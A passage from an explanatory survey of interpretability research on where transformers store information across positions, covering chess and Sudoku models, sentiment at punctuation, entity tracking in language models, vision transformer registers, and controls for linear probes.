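One attention head explains part of the shift from h4 to g6. In layer 12, it often attends from the target of the first move to the target of the third, so it brings information about the later move to the square where the network needs it. The head has 4,096 attention weights per board, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight from the first move's target to the third's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

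To read the third move directly, Jenner and colleagues built a probe with the same form as an attention score. Given the target square x of the first move, it estimates the probability that the third move lands on square y:

P(y | x) = softmax over y of (h[y] · Uᵀ V h[x])

U and V are trained matrices. The probe picked the right square out of 64 in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe always compares two vectors, so its success means that the pair determines the third move. This is slightly weaker than saying that the vector at h4 alone identifies the rook's move.

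Several findings qualify the rule that Leela stores a move at its square. Patching the third move's starting square had little effect, as did patching the target square of the opponent's reply, and the researchers don't know why. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the results are weaker in the other puzzles. Leela also has an unusual component, an MLP that takes in all 64 squares' vectors at once and adjusts the attention scores, so one square's vector can affect where heads attend elsewhere on the board.

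Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's target square was also important, but how important depended on the kind of puzzle. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, and barely visible when the fourth and fifth did. For the seventh move, probe accuracy was low but still above that for a random network. Patching the squares of the opponent's moves again had almost no effect, although probes could read information about those moves.

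Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. So a square's vector can hold a future move from a line that Leela doesn't end up playing.

### When the network discards what it has stored

Leela sometimes represents the winning line internally but plays a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) passed the 64 vectors from each layer straight to the output stage to see which move that layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not.

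In these failed puzzles, the future moves were still represented where Jenner and colleagues had found them. Patching the third-move square had an unusually large effect, and a probe on pairs of squares reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. The change was in the late layers, which favour safe moves, while 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the failed puzzles.

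In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step. Only the final MLP remained, and it processes each square separately, so the preference changed without any information moving between squares. Even a correct reading from the correct square, one step before the output, would have mispredicted the network's move.

### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

Leela receives a board, but some game-playing transformers receive only a list of moves, so their token positions don't correspond to squares. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found that linear probes can read the state of every square from the model's activations, provided they classify pieces by whether they belong to the player to move rather than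 by color. The model represents different squares along different directions within a vector rather than at different token positions.

A model that solves Sudoku organises its board differently. In Sudoku, each of 81 cells must hold a digit from 1 to 9, with no repeats in any row, column or 3×3 box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions written out as sequences of tokens. Each placement, such as "row 3, column 5 is 9", is one token. The given digits come first, followed by a marker token and then the steps of the solution. The model fills in the whole grid correctly for 97.5% of new puzzles.

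The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the marker, where the model has read all the given digits but has not yet placed any of its own:

| Question | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The second set of probes is exact, although it tests single cells. A digit can go in an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a probe can add up three "already present" features and check that the total is zero. The same features can't identify the digit in a filled cell. Suppose the top left cell contains a 7, and there are 5s elsewhere in its row, column and box. Both digits are then present in all three, so the features don't show which one is in the cell.

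The directions of the second set of probes support this explanation. If each probe direction is the sum of a row, a column and a box direction, all orthogonal and of equal length, then the cosine similarity between two cells' probes should be 1/3 when the cells share one of the three and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none.

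The model also uses these features. In 300 puzzles, the researchers changed three features at the marker so that the digit the model was about to place appeared to be in the cell's row, column and box already. The model's first choice changed in 99% of cases.

They conclude that the model represents the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of cell by cell. This is convincing for the vector at the marker, the one position where the 80% was measured. It is less clear for the network as a whole, because the digit in each given cell is still available at the token that introduced it. Attention heads in the middle layers attend from the marker to those tokens, often to the ones for a single box or a band of three boxes. The model can therefore look up a cell's digit when needed, just as a language model can fetch a fact from the end of a name, and has little need to copy all the digits into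 one vector.

The model keeps updating its summary by rows, columns and boxes after the marker, so at every step of the solution the newest token's vector describes the whole current board. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes to later tokens, the share of exactly correct readings fell towards zero as the grid filled up, but the AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers. The directions therefore still separated present digits from absent ones perfectly. Only the thresholds were wrong, because the researchers had fitted them to a nearly empty grid, where most digits are absent from most rows.

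## Where does a transformer keep a fact about a whole sentence or image?

A fact about a chess square has an obvious place on the board, even if the network stores it elsewhere. The mood of a sentence or the subject of a photograph has no such place. Suppose a story mentions that John hates parties and ends with "John feels very". A language model could handle John's dislike in three ways:

- It could leave the information at "hates", the evidence position, and fetch it when it has to predict his mood.
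- It could combine "John", "hates" and "parties" at a later token, such as the comma after "parties", and read the result there.
- It could leave the pieces uncombined at their own tokens until a question requires the combination.

These can occur together, and in the best-studied case, sentiment, the first two do.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They then traced how GPT-2 Small completes a short review that calls a film incredible, says the writer loved it, and ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". Nine attention heads are mostly responsible for the completion. Some carry sentiment straight from "incredible" and "loved" to the last token. Others write it at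 the word "movie" in the conclusion, and later heads read it there. The researchers call this storage of information at a neutral token the summarization motif.

A harder task uses stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The prompt ends with one of the names followed by "feels very", so the correct completion depends on who feels what. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that fetch the answer attend mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words before it. These heads write the sentiment to the repeated name and to "feels", where later heads read it. The sentiment is therefore stored at two or more positions in turn before the model outputs the answer.

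To measure how much the commas contribute, Tigges and colleagues took the attention heads' value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences. They recorded the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "excited" and "nervous".

| Where they replaced the value vectors | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Phrases without the commas | −38% |
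| Commas alone | −37% |

Patching the two commas, which carry no sentiment of their own, had about as much effect as patching all the words before them. Patching only the words would therefore have revealed about half of the effect.

The researchers froze the attention weights during this test. Otherwise, replacing the comma could make a later head put less weight on it and more on "hates", and the answer would hardly change even though the head reads the comma in an ordinary run. With frozen weights, every head takes the same proportion from each position as before, so the effects of two separate replacements also add up (here, 38 + 37 = 75), at least until later layers process them.

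Because the test freezes attention, it does not show whether the model needs the commas. If attention were free to change, the model might recover the same information from the words.

Distance also matters. In another version, the researchers put irrelevant sentences about hats after each preference, then measured the effect of replacing the full stops relative to that of replacing the phrases before them. With no added text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with ten added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The added text moves the full stop and the phrase equally far from the question, so a general preference for nearby tokens would not explain the rise. The ratio could have risen because the full stops gained influence or because the phrases lost it. Distance is also not the only factor, since the commas in the first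 test had a ratio of 0.97 without any added text.

### The same test on real reviews

Invented stories have a rigid form, so Tigges and colleagues turned to one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept the reviews that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction from the model's vectors at every layer, either at all tokens or only at commas. Guessing between the two classes would give 50% accuracy, 50 points below the starting level.

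| Change to the model | Accuracy | Points lost | Share of the 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 38 | 76% |
| Remove it at commas only | 82% | 18 | 36% |
| Replace each comma's whole vector with an average comma | 81% | 19 | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, removing the sentiment direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. The researchers therefore attribute nearly half of the direction's effect to commas. Commas look less important when the effect is measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18%, about a quarter as much, when it was removed only at commas.

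In the last row, erasing everything specific to a comma did only slightly more harm than erasing only the sentiment direction, so the comma's vector seems to contribute little besides sentiment to this task. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy and logit difference by less than 1%.

### Do other models summarise at punctuation?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked which tokens hold the most information about the preceding text, whatever its subject. They combined one token's vectors from all layers into a single vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The score for token i is

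C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

where e_i is the combined vector and w_1 to w_{i−1} are the earlier tokens. A low score means a good reconstruction. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks gave the best scores, while nouns were among the worst.

This extends the finding beyond sentiment, but recovering the earlier text with a decoder does not show that the model reads it from there. The researchers also deleted such tokens from the input. Deleting punctuation lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test with facts scattered through a long text. Deleting common function words lowered the scores to 36.5% and 33.1%. These losses are weak evidence that the model stores earlier text in these tokens, because words like "in" and "and" also contribute to a sentence's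 meaning, and text without them is unlike most of what the model trained on.

A more direct test found large differences between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. One layer at a time, they zeroed the vectors at full stops and question marks to test whether the model needs them, and separately zeroed all the other vectors to test whether the punctuation vectors are enough. The punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

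Part of the GPT-2 result has a simpler explanation than summarising. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the question mark at the end of the puzzle is the first position with access to the whole question. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was enough for a high score, as we would expect of such a position.

The full stop gives better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the text the new vector came from in about 60% of cases when the swap was made at layer 4, compared with about 20% at the layers before and after. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. At that layer, swapping the vectors at the words of the first sentence stopped working, as it should if the sentence's content had by then moved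 to the full stop. In Gemma, swapping the vector at the full stop had almost no effect.

So the summarization motif does not hold for all language models. The researchers suggest that the length of text each model can process might explain the difference, but three models are too few to tell. For the metaphor sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the full stop did hold the fact and influence the answer.

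### Box contents that the model assembles on request

Sentiment is a single value that helps predict many later words. Other facts are numerous and rarely needed, such as the contents of seven boxes when a question will ask about only one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a text of this kind, which lists what is in each box and then gives instructions such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

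A person might keep a running list for every box. To see whether a model does, the researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the", with one probe per set for each of 100 possible objects:

- A global probe chooses between eight answers: one of the seven boxes, or nowhere.
- A local probe decides whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- A mention probe decides whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

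Because most objects are absent from any given text, the researchers also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30%, where guessing gives about 12%, while the local probes came close to 90%, where guessing gives 50%. The mention probes also did well. So the vector contains information about which objects have appeared, but groups them only by whether they are in the box in question. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, showed the same pattern.

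The global state might still be spread over earlier tokens, with each box's contents stored at the token for that box's number. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box-number tokens in the instructions for the box's contents up to that point. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probes detect, and precision is the share of detections that are correct.

| Where the probes read | Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
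|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| Box number in an instruction | CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | CodeLlama-13B | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in every row, but precision differs. Most of the objects that the probes report at the box numbers are not in the box, whereas most of those they report two tokens after the number in the question are. The researchers conclude that the model assembles information about a box's contents only after it has read which box the question is about.

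The researchers trained the probes at the instructions only on the last layer, whose vectors no later token can read. The probes could therefore have missed a running list in a middle layer that helped later tokens and faded before the end of the network. Such a list is less likely, though, given how the heads in CodeLlama-13B retrieve objects. The researchers traced both an object from the opening description and one that a later instruction added to the same box. In each case, the model located the object through its own phrase and copied it from there.

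The prompts may also have made tracking look worse than it is. The probing experiments used prompts without worked examples, and with such prompts Llama-3.1-70B gave the complete correct contents only 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the number of changes to the box. With two worked examples, it did so 57% to 91% of the time. A model that follows the task better might keep better lists. The Sudoku model, which trained only on full grids, does keep a description of the whole board at its newest token.

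### Last entity tokens and a removal mark in the wrong place

Even for boxes, the model combines some of the evidence before it reaches the question. In "the peach is in Box 1", heads at the box number, the last of the two entities, attend to the whole phrase and collect a pointer to the peach. When the question names Box 1, later heads find the earlier number and use that pointer to reach the object. The last entity token therefore stores a single pair, as in the entity-binding studies, while the full list of a box's contents appears only at the question.

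Removing an object works differently. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect that the jar was gone at both "jar" and the box number. Tang and colleagues erased the removal signal at each token in turn to see which one affected the model's output. CodeLlama-13B listed the jar again when they erased the signal at "jar", but not when they erased it at the box number, even though the probes had performed better there.

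When the model processes "jar", it has not yet read "Box 2", so the mark there can mean "removed" but not "removed from Box 2". The researchers therefore predicted that the model would leave out an object even when the instruction named the wrong box. They wrote texts in which a hat is in Box 3 and an instruction removes the hat from Box 0, then asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and an instruction removed one pill, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the other in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%.

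Erasing the mark at the object's token repaired 59% to 74% of these errors, at the best layer for each model and type of text. It worked less well when an object left one box and later went into another, because the model then has to get the order of the two instructions right.

### Images and their background patches

In a vision transformer, every patch can receive information from every other patch, not only from earlier ones. Many of these models also have a class token, an extra position that corresponds to no patch. Its final vector serves as a summary of the image, so one might expect facts about the whole image to stay there.

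In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found some facts about a whole image in patches of plain background. They were studying DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from unlabelled photographs. Most of its patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These long vectors belonged mostly to patches that looked like their neighbours, such as areas of uniform background. They stood out from around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after a third of training and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

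The researchers trained classifiers that received just one vector from each image:

| Vector | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| High-norm patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |

A single background patch was enough to identify the type of an aircraft elsewhere in the picture, so a probe for "aircraft" could succeed on a patch of sky.

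The same high-norm patches held less information about their own positions and pixels. A linear probe identified a patch's place in the grid 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches but only 22.8% for high-norm ones, and it also reconstructed the high-norm patches' pixels less accurately. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses their vectors to hold information about the whole image. The loss resembles token erasure at the end of a name.

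Full stops and patches of sky have little content of their own, which may leave room for other information. A full stop also comes after the sentence it summarises, so it has access to the whole sentence. Every patch has access to the whole image, so only the first explanation applies to patches of sky.

The ImageNet column also shows that ordinary patches are not purely local. One random ordinary patch was enough to pick the right class out of 1,000 in 65.8% of images, although in many cases the patch probably lay on the object itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, likewise found that many patches encode similar SAE features. In the first layer, a feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fitted within one patch. Features in deeper layers, such as one for the foreheads of various animals, drew on more of the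 image.

### How general is the effect?

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models. In every model, they classified the 2% of patches with the highest norms as outliers, whether or not these stood out from the rest.

| Model | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
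| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The figures are ImageNet accuracies from a single patch. The small DINOv2, which has no real outliers, serves as a control, and its two scores are nearly the same. The effect also appears in OpenCLIP and DeiT3, so it does not require a very large model.

Swin and PVT, which merge patches or shrink the grid between stages, do not fit the pattern. PVT's outliers were worse for classification, but their position in the grid could be predicted from them 100% of the time, possibly because they always appear at the same few places. A large norm alone therefore does not identify the patches that hold global information.

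### How the information reaches the background

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, studied background patches in the large DINOv2 that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object patch did. At layer 15, these patches put about 40% of their attention on the class token. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17, and the class token began to attend to them more than to other patches around layers 18 to 20. So the class token's summary first moves to these background patches and later returns to the class token.

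To test whether the first step causes the others, the researchers limited the attention weight that any patch could put on the class token and spread the excess over the other positions. The average norm of the selected patches was 523 with no limit, 289 with a limit of 0.2, and 124 with a limit of zero, a drop of 76%. The norm of ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49. The share of the class token's attention that went to the selected patches dropped from 0.286 to 0.115, although the limit did not apply to the class token's own attention.

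The remaining norm of 124 is still more than twice that of ordinary patches, so reading the class token is only part of the cause. The MLPs also contribute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than ten MLP neurons in OpenCLIP that were strongly active at outlier patches and appeared to produce their large norms.

The researchers also used those neurons to move the storage position. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared at the chosen patch. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Switching the neurons off cut OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model needs this information or computation somewhere, but the location can change.

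Moving outliers can make an image model more robust to attacks that mislead it with a word written in the picture. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, where the outliers displaced the local content, and robustness improved by 43%.

### What register tokens change

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model register tokens to hold this information. A register token is an extra position with a learned starting vector and no patch of its own. The model can write to it and read from it in every layer, and its final vector is normally discarded. When they trained models with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. One register was enough for this, but they settled on four. On one set of photographs, adding registers raised the score of a method that finds objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2, but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 for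 OpenCLIP.

Registers also work without retraining. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token, initially a vector of zeros, and moved the outlier neurons' activations to it. In the large DINOv2, a classifier on this token's final vector reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a classifier on an outlier patch in the original model. A classifier on a patch at the centre of the image reached 73.3%. The extra token started with no image content, so attention must have brought in everything the classifier used.

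However, cleaner patches do not make the image summary easier to trace. The class token's update in the last attention layer is a sum of contributions from patches and registers. Lappe and Giese (*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, 2025) computed the update from each group separately in DINOv2 models with registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same result as the full sum, but in the largest, the registers alone came closer to it than the patches did. For one photograph, the patch contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated.

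In a model with registers, most of the class token's summary of the image may come through the registers, which have no location in the image. A map of the class token's attention over the patches looks tidy, but its bright areas may not be the main source of the summary. Registers make it hard to trace where a fact came from, much as whole-board pooling does in KataGo.

Comparing raw vectors can also mislead researchers about what registers hold. In the largest model, the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, so it appeared to hold nothing about any of them. Lappe and Giese showed that a few channels with very large values dominate this comparison. The model scales those channels down before the vector enters attention, and the remaining channels can still differ from image to image. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*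 (2026) found that, in models that generate images, the registers with the highest norms gave the worst probe results, while those with moderate norms held varied information about the image.

Whether the registers add useful information beyond the class token's summary depends on the task. Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to a classifier that already used the class token and the average patch, and accuracy barely changed. The registers do seem to help with the appearance of a scene. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) notes earlier evidence that registers encode lighting, blur and style. Drexlin and colleagues gave an image decoder the registers as well as all the patches, and its generated images were closer to real ones, scoring 9.8% better on a standard measure.

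For these generated images, a separate network predicted the registers from the patches, so the patches together must already have contained the information it used. A register can therefore make a fact easy to read at one position even when the fact can also be recovered from many others. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) builds on this by giving each image in a sequence its own registers, letting the registers exchange information across the sequence, and keeping them for later tasks.

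## What follows when a probe succeeds or fails at one position?

In a large vision model, a probe on a patch of sky can identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture. This shows that the patch's vector contains the information. It does not show that the model worked it out there, keeps it only there or needs it there. For a feature F and a position t, these are four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
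|---|---|
| A probe can decode F at t | The probe beats baselines that know only the token at t |
| The network computed F at t | F appears at t after some layer, was in none of the vectors that layer took in, and is more than separate copies of its inputs |
| The network stores F only at t | Probes fail at other positions, and replacing all the others together, once F has formed, leaves the output unchanged |
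| The network uses F from t | Changing F at t changes the output |

A probe can succeed at a token even when the model does not use the information there. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B the text "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The answer depends on the country, which the model never writes. At the last token, a probe (a simple classifier) identified the country in 92% to 100% of cases from layer 12 on. Up to layer 20, replacing the whole vector there with one from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer. At the last token of the city's name, the same replacement in layers 4 to 12 produced the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The country is readable at both tokens, but in these layers the model uses it only from the city's name.

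### When the token alone explains the score

Suppose a collection of 100,000 tokens contains "York" 1,000 times, and 900 of these follow "New". At layer 0, before any attention, the vector for "York" is the same every time, apart from any position signal. A probe that predicts "New York" at every "York" and nowhere else is right on 90% of them, although it has no access to the previous word. Over the whole collection it makes 100 mistakes, an accuracy of 99.9%.

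A probe at layer 10 that scores 90% on "York" tokens therefore provides no evidence about context, because it only matches the layer-0 baseline. A probe that scores 95% makes half as many errors as the baseline. If the test set contains "New York" and other uses of "York" in equal numbers, the layer-0 score falls to 50%, and any accuracy above that must come from context.

Something similar happens in real data. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme, using the vector at the last token. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 79.8% a fifth of the way into the network, while probes trained on random numbers scored about 50%. But the probe at layer 0 scored 72.5%. The layer-0 vector represents only the last token, and a rhyme takes two words, so that probe must have learned which final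 tokens are common in rhyming pairs. Attention and the MLPs therefore account for only about seven of the roughly thirty points above the random baseline.

When Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters of each word, the last token was a single letter. The layer-0 score fell to 56.3% while the deeper layer's score rose to 85.1%, widening the gap to 29 points. In GPT-2, the layer-0 score rose instead, from 63.4% to 71.7%. This may be because GPT-2's input vectors also encode a token's position in the text, which indicates how many letters the words have once they are split.

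### More controls for a successful probe

An untrained network makes a stricter baseline than the raw input. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to extract one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at place D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, this gives 15. From the token for D, linear probes predicted the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96 (R² is the share of variation a prediction explains). A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50, which makes the trained network look impressive. But probes on the same networks before training sometimes did nearly as well. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. Random attention weights still mix the tokens, and random MLPs still combine them nonlinearly, so a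 linear probe has much more to work with than three raw numbers.

Probes can also memorise tokens. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a word's most frequent letter. In an early run with about 100 words, a probe on Qwen3-8B scored 100% when training and test examples could share words, but only 35.8% when they could not. Always guessing the most common answer scored 30.9%. The 35.8% understated what a probe could recover, because there were too few words to learn from. With 6,000 words, a probe scored 84.5% on words that were not in its training data, compared with 25.6% for guessing.

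Shuffled labels are a weaker check. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on random labels and called the difference between the real-label and random-label scores selectivity. This exposes a probe flexible enough to fit any labels, but it would not expose the "York" shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the token "York" and the label "New York". *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore added a classifier that was given only the words of the text. The study's probes scored higher than probes trained on shuffled labels in all five models, and higher than the text-only classifier across most layers in three.

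For a feature such as "New York", a researcher can't hold out the token "York". The best control is a minimal pair with the same token at the reading position, such as "in New York" and "in old York". Any difference between the two vectors at "York" must come from the context.

### Copied or computed?

The difference may only be a trace of the word "New". Merin made ten copies of each arithmetic question in a set, changing a single digit, and found that the digit left a trace at the last token of the prompt. An irrelevant number and a colour word in an added sentence also left traces there. A probe for the sum a + b at that token may therefore be reading a and b and adding them itself.

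To test whether a probe had found a combination of a and b, Merin compared it with a baseline probe trained on separate codes for the two numbers, which can compute only scores of the form f(a) + g(b). A probe that outperforms this baseline has found a combination, but not necessarily the sum, because a general mixture of a and b makes a − b readable too. Merin therefore used two versions of each problem, one that adds and one that subtracts, since a computed result should change with the operation. In small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, even this test was positive at positions where the model did not use the value.

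A probe's evidence can also be traced to the tokens it came from. An attention head's output at t is a sum with one term per source token, so the score of a linear probe on head outputs can also be split by source token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) used this to study relations such as parent and child. Just before Llama 3.1 8B generated the second name, probes on the heads' full outputs identified the right relation out of five in 91% of cases. Probes limited to the heads' contributions from the end of the first name did so in 65%, so other tokens supplied much of the evidence. Popovič and Färber note that the per-token scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. A source token's value vector may also contain information from still earlier tokens.

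### Letters at the word and at the answer

A word's last letter is the same in every context, so a probe that finds it just before the model answers a question could be reading something stored with the word or something the question prompted. Acharya and colleagues separated these two possibilities in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question (The word "cat" appears in this sentence), the end of that sentence, and the answer position after a question. They compared each probe with a floor, the best prediction from simple facts about the word, such as its length and its letters regardless of order. The table gives average accuracy above that floor, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

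| Property | At the word | End of neutral sentence | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 50.8 | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 31.4 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.3 |

The models store a word's letters at the word's position, and much of this information comes from the token itself, since 73% of the last-letter signal was already present at layer 0. Asking the question adds a second signal at the answer position, mostly in the second half of the network, and only this second signal grows with model size. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was easier to read at the word (30.7 points) than at the answer (25.7). In Phi-4, one of the largest, it was easier to read at the answer (43.4) than at the word (34.4).

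Word length is readable almost only at the answer position, so a probe at the word would miss it.

The choice of baseline changed some conclusions. When the researchers removed the question from a prompt with three worked examples, about half of the last-letter signal seemed to remain when compared with guessing the most common letter, but none remained when compared with the word-only floor.

Acharya and colleagues kept test words out of training but not test tokens. If "teacher" and "farmer" both end in the token "er", a probe can learn from one that this token ends in "r" and succeed on the other without generalising about spelling. Some of what the probe decodes at the word may therefore be token identity, especially at layer 0. The preceding text also matters a little, since changing "The word" to "In the word" moved last-letter accuracy by about four points. The researchers made no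 interventions, so the results show what a probe can decode, not whether the models use it.

### Why a probe can miss information that is there

When a probe fails at one position, the information may be at another token, as with word length, or on a neighbouring square, as in the boards where a 1×1 probe fails and a shifted one succeeds. It may also be spread over several positions, none of which is enough alone. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compressed blocks of positions and layers into short codes, then measured how much information each code carries about the next token. Recent positions were the most informative, but earlier blocks still contributed.

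Even at the right position, a signal can be too small for an ordinary probe to detect. When Merin trained probes on one prompt at a time, they identified the changed digit at the last token in only 12% to 27% of cases, where guessing gives 10%. With about 45,000 training questions, the best score was 52%. The ten copies of a question differ only in that digit and its effects, so Merin subtracted their average from each vector to remove what they share. A probe on the remainder identified the digit in 79% to 97% of cases on average, depending on the model. This second probe needs all ten copies, so it can't identify the digit from a single new prompt, but it does prove that the digit is present where the ordinary probe nearly failed.

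A linear probe can also fail to recover a concept that has its own direction, if the vector holds more concepts than it has dimensions (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*).

Sometimes the researcher reads from the wrong token. Software often pads short prompts to equal length. Gemma 2 pads them on the left, but the first version of Acharya and colleagues' code expected padding on the right, so it read Gemma's answers from the wrong position. Gemma 2 9B scored 9.8% on naming first letters at first, and 100% once the team let it answer freely.

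### One vector per sentence or one per token

The last token is a natural choice for reading a property of a whole sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe reads only the last token, usually a punctuation mark, because an error can come as late as "itself" in "The cats licked itself". On a standard set of good and bad sentences, the probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.79, while scoring each sentence by the probability the model gave it reached 0.58.

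The study also compares reading every token with reading only the last for a different target, the average log-probability per word. At token t, the target was the average over the first t tokens, and at the last token it was the average for the sentence. The table adds the variance each regression left unexplained, calculated as (1 − R²) times the variance of the target.

| Model | R², every token | R², last token | Unexplained, every token | Unexplained, last token |
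|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 7.22 | 1.86 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
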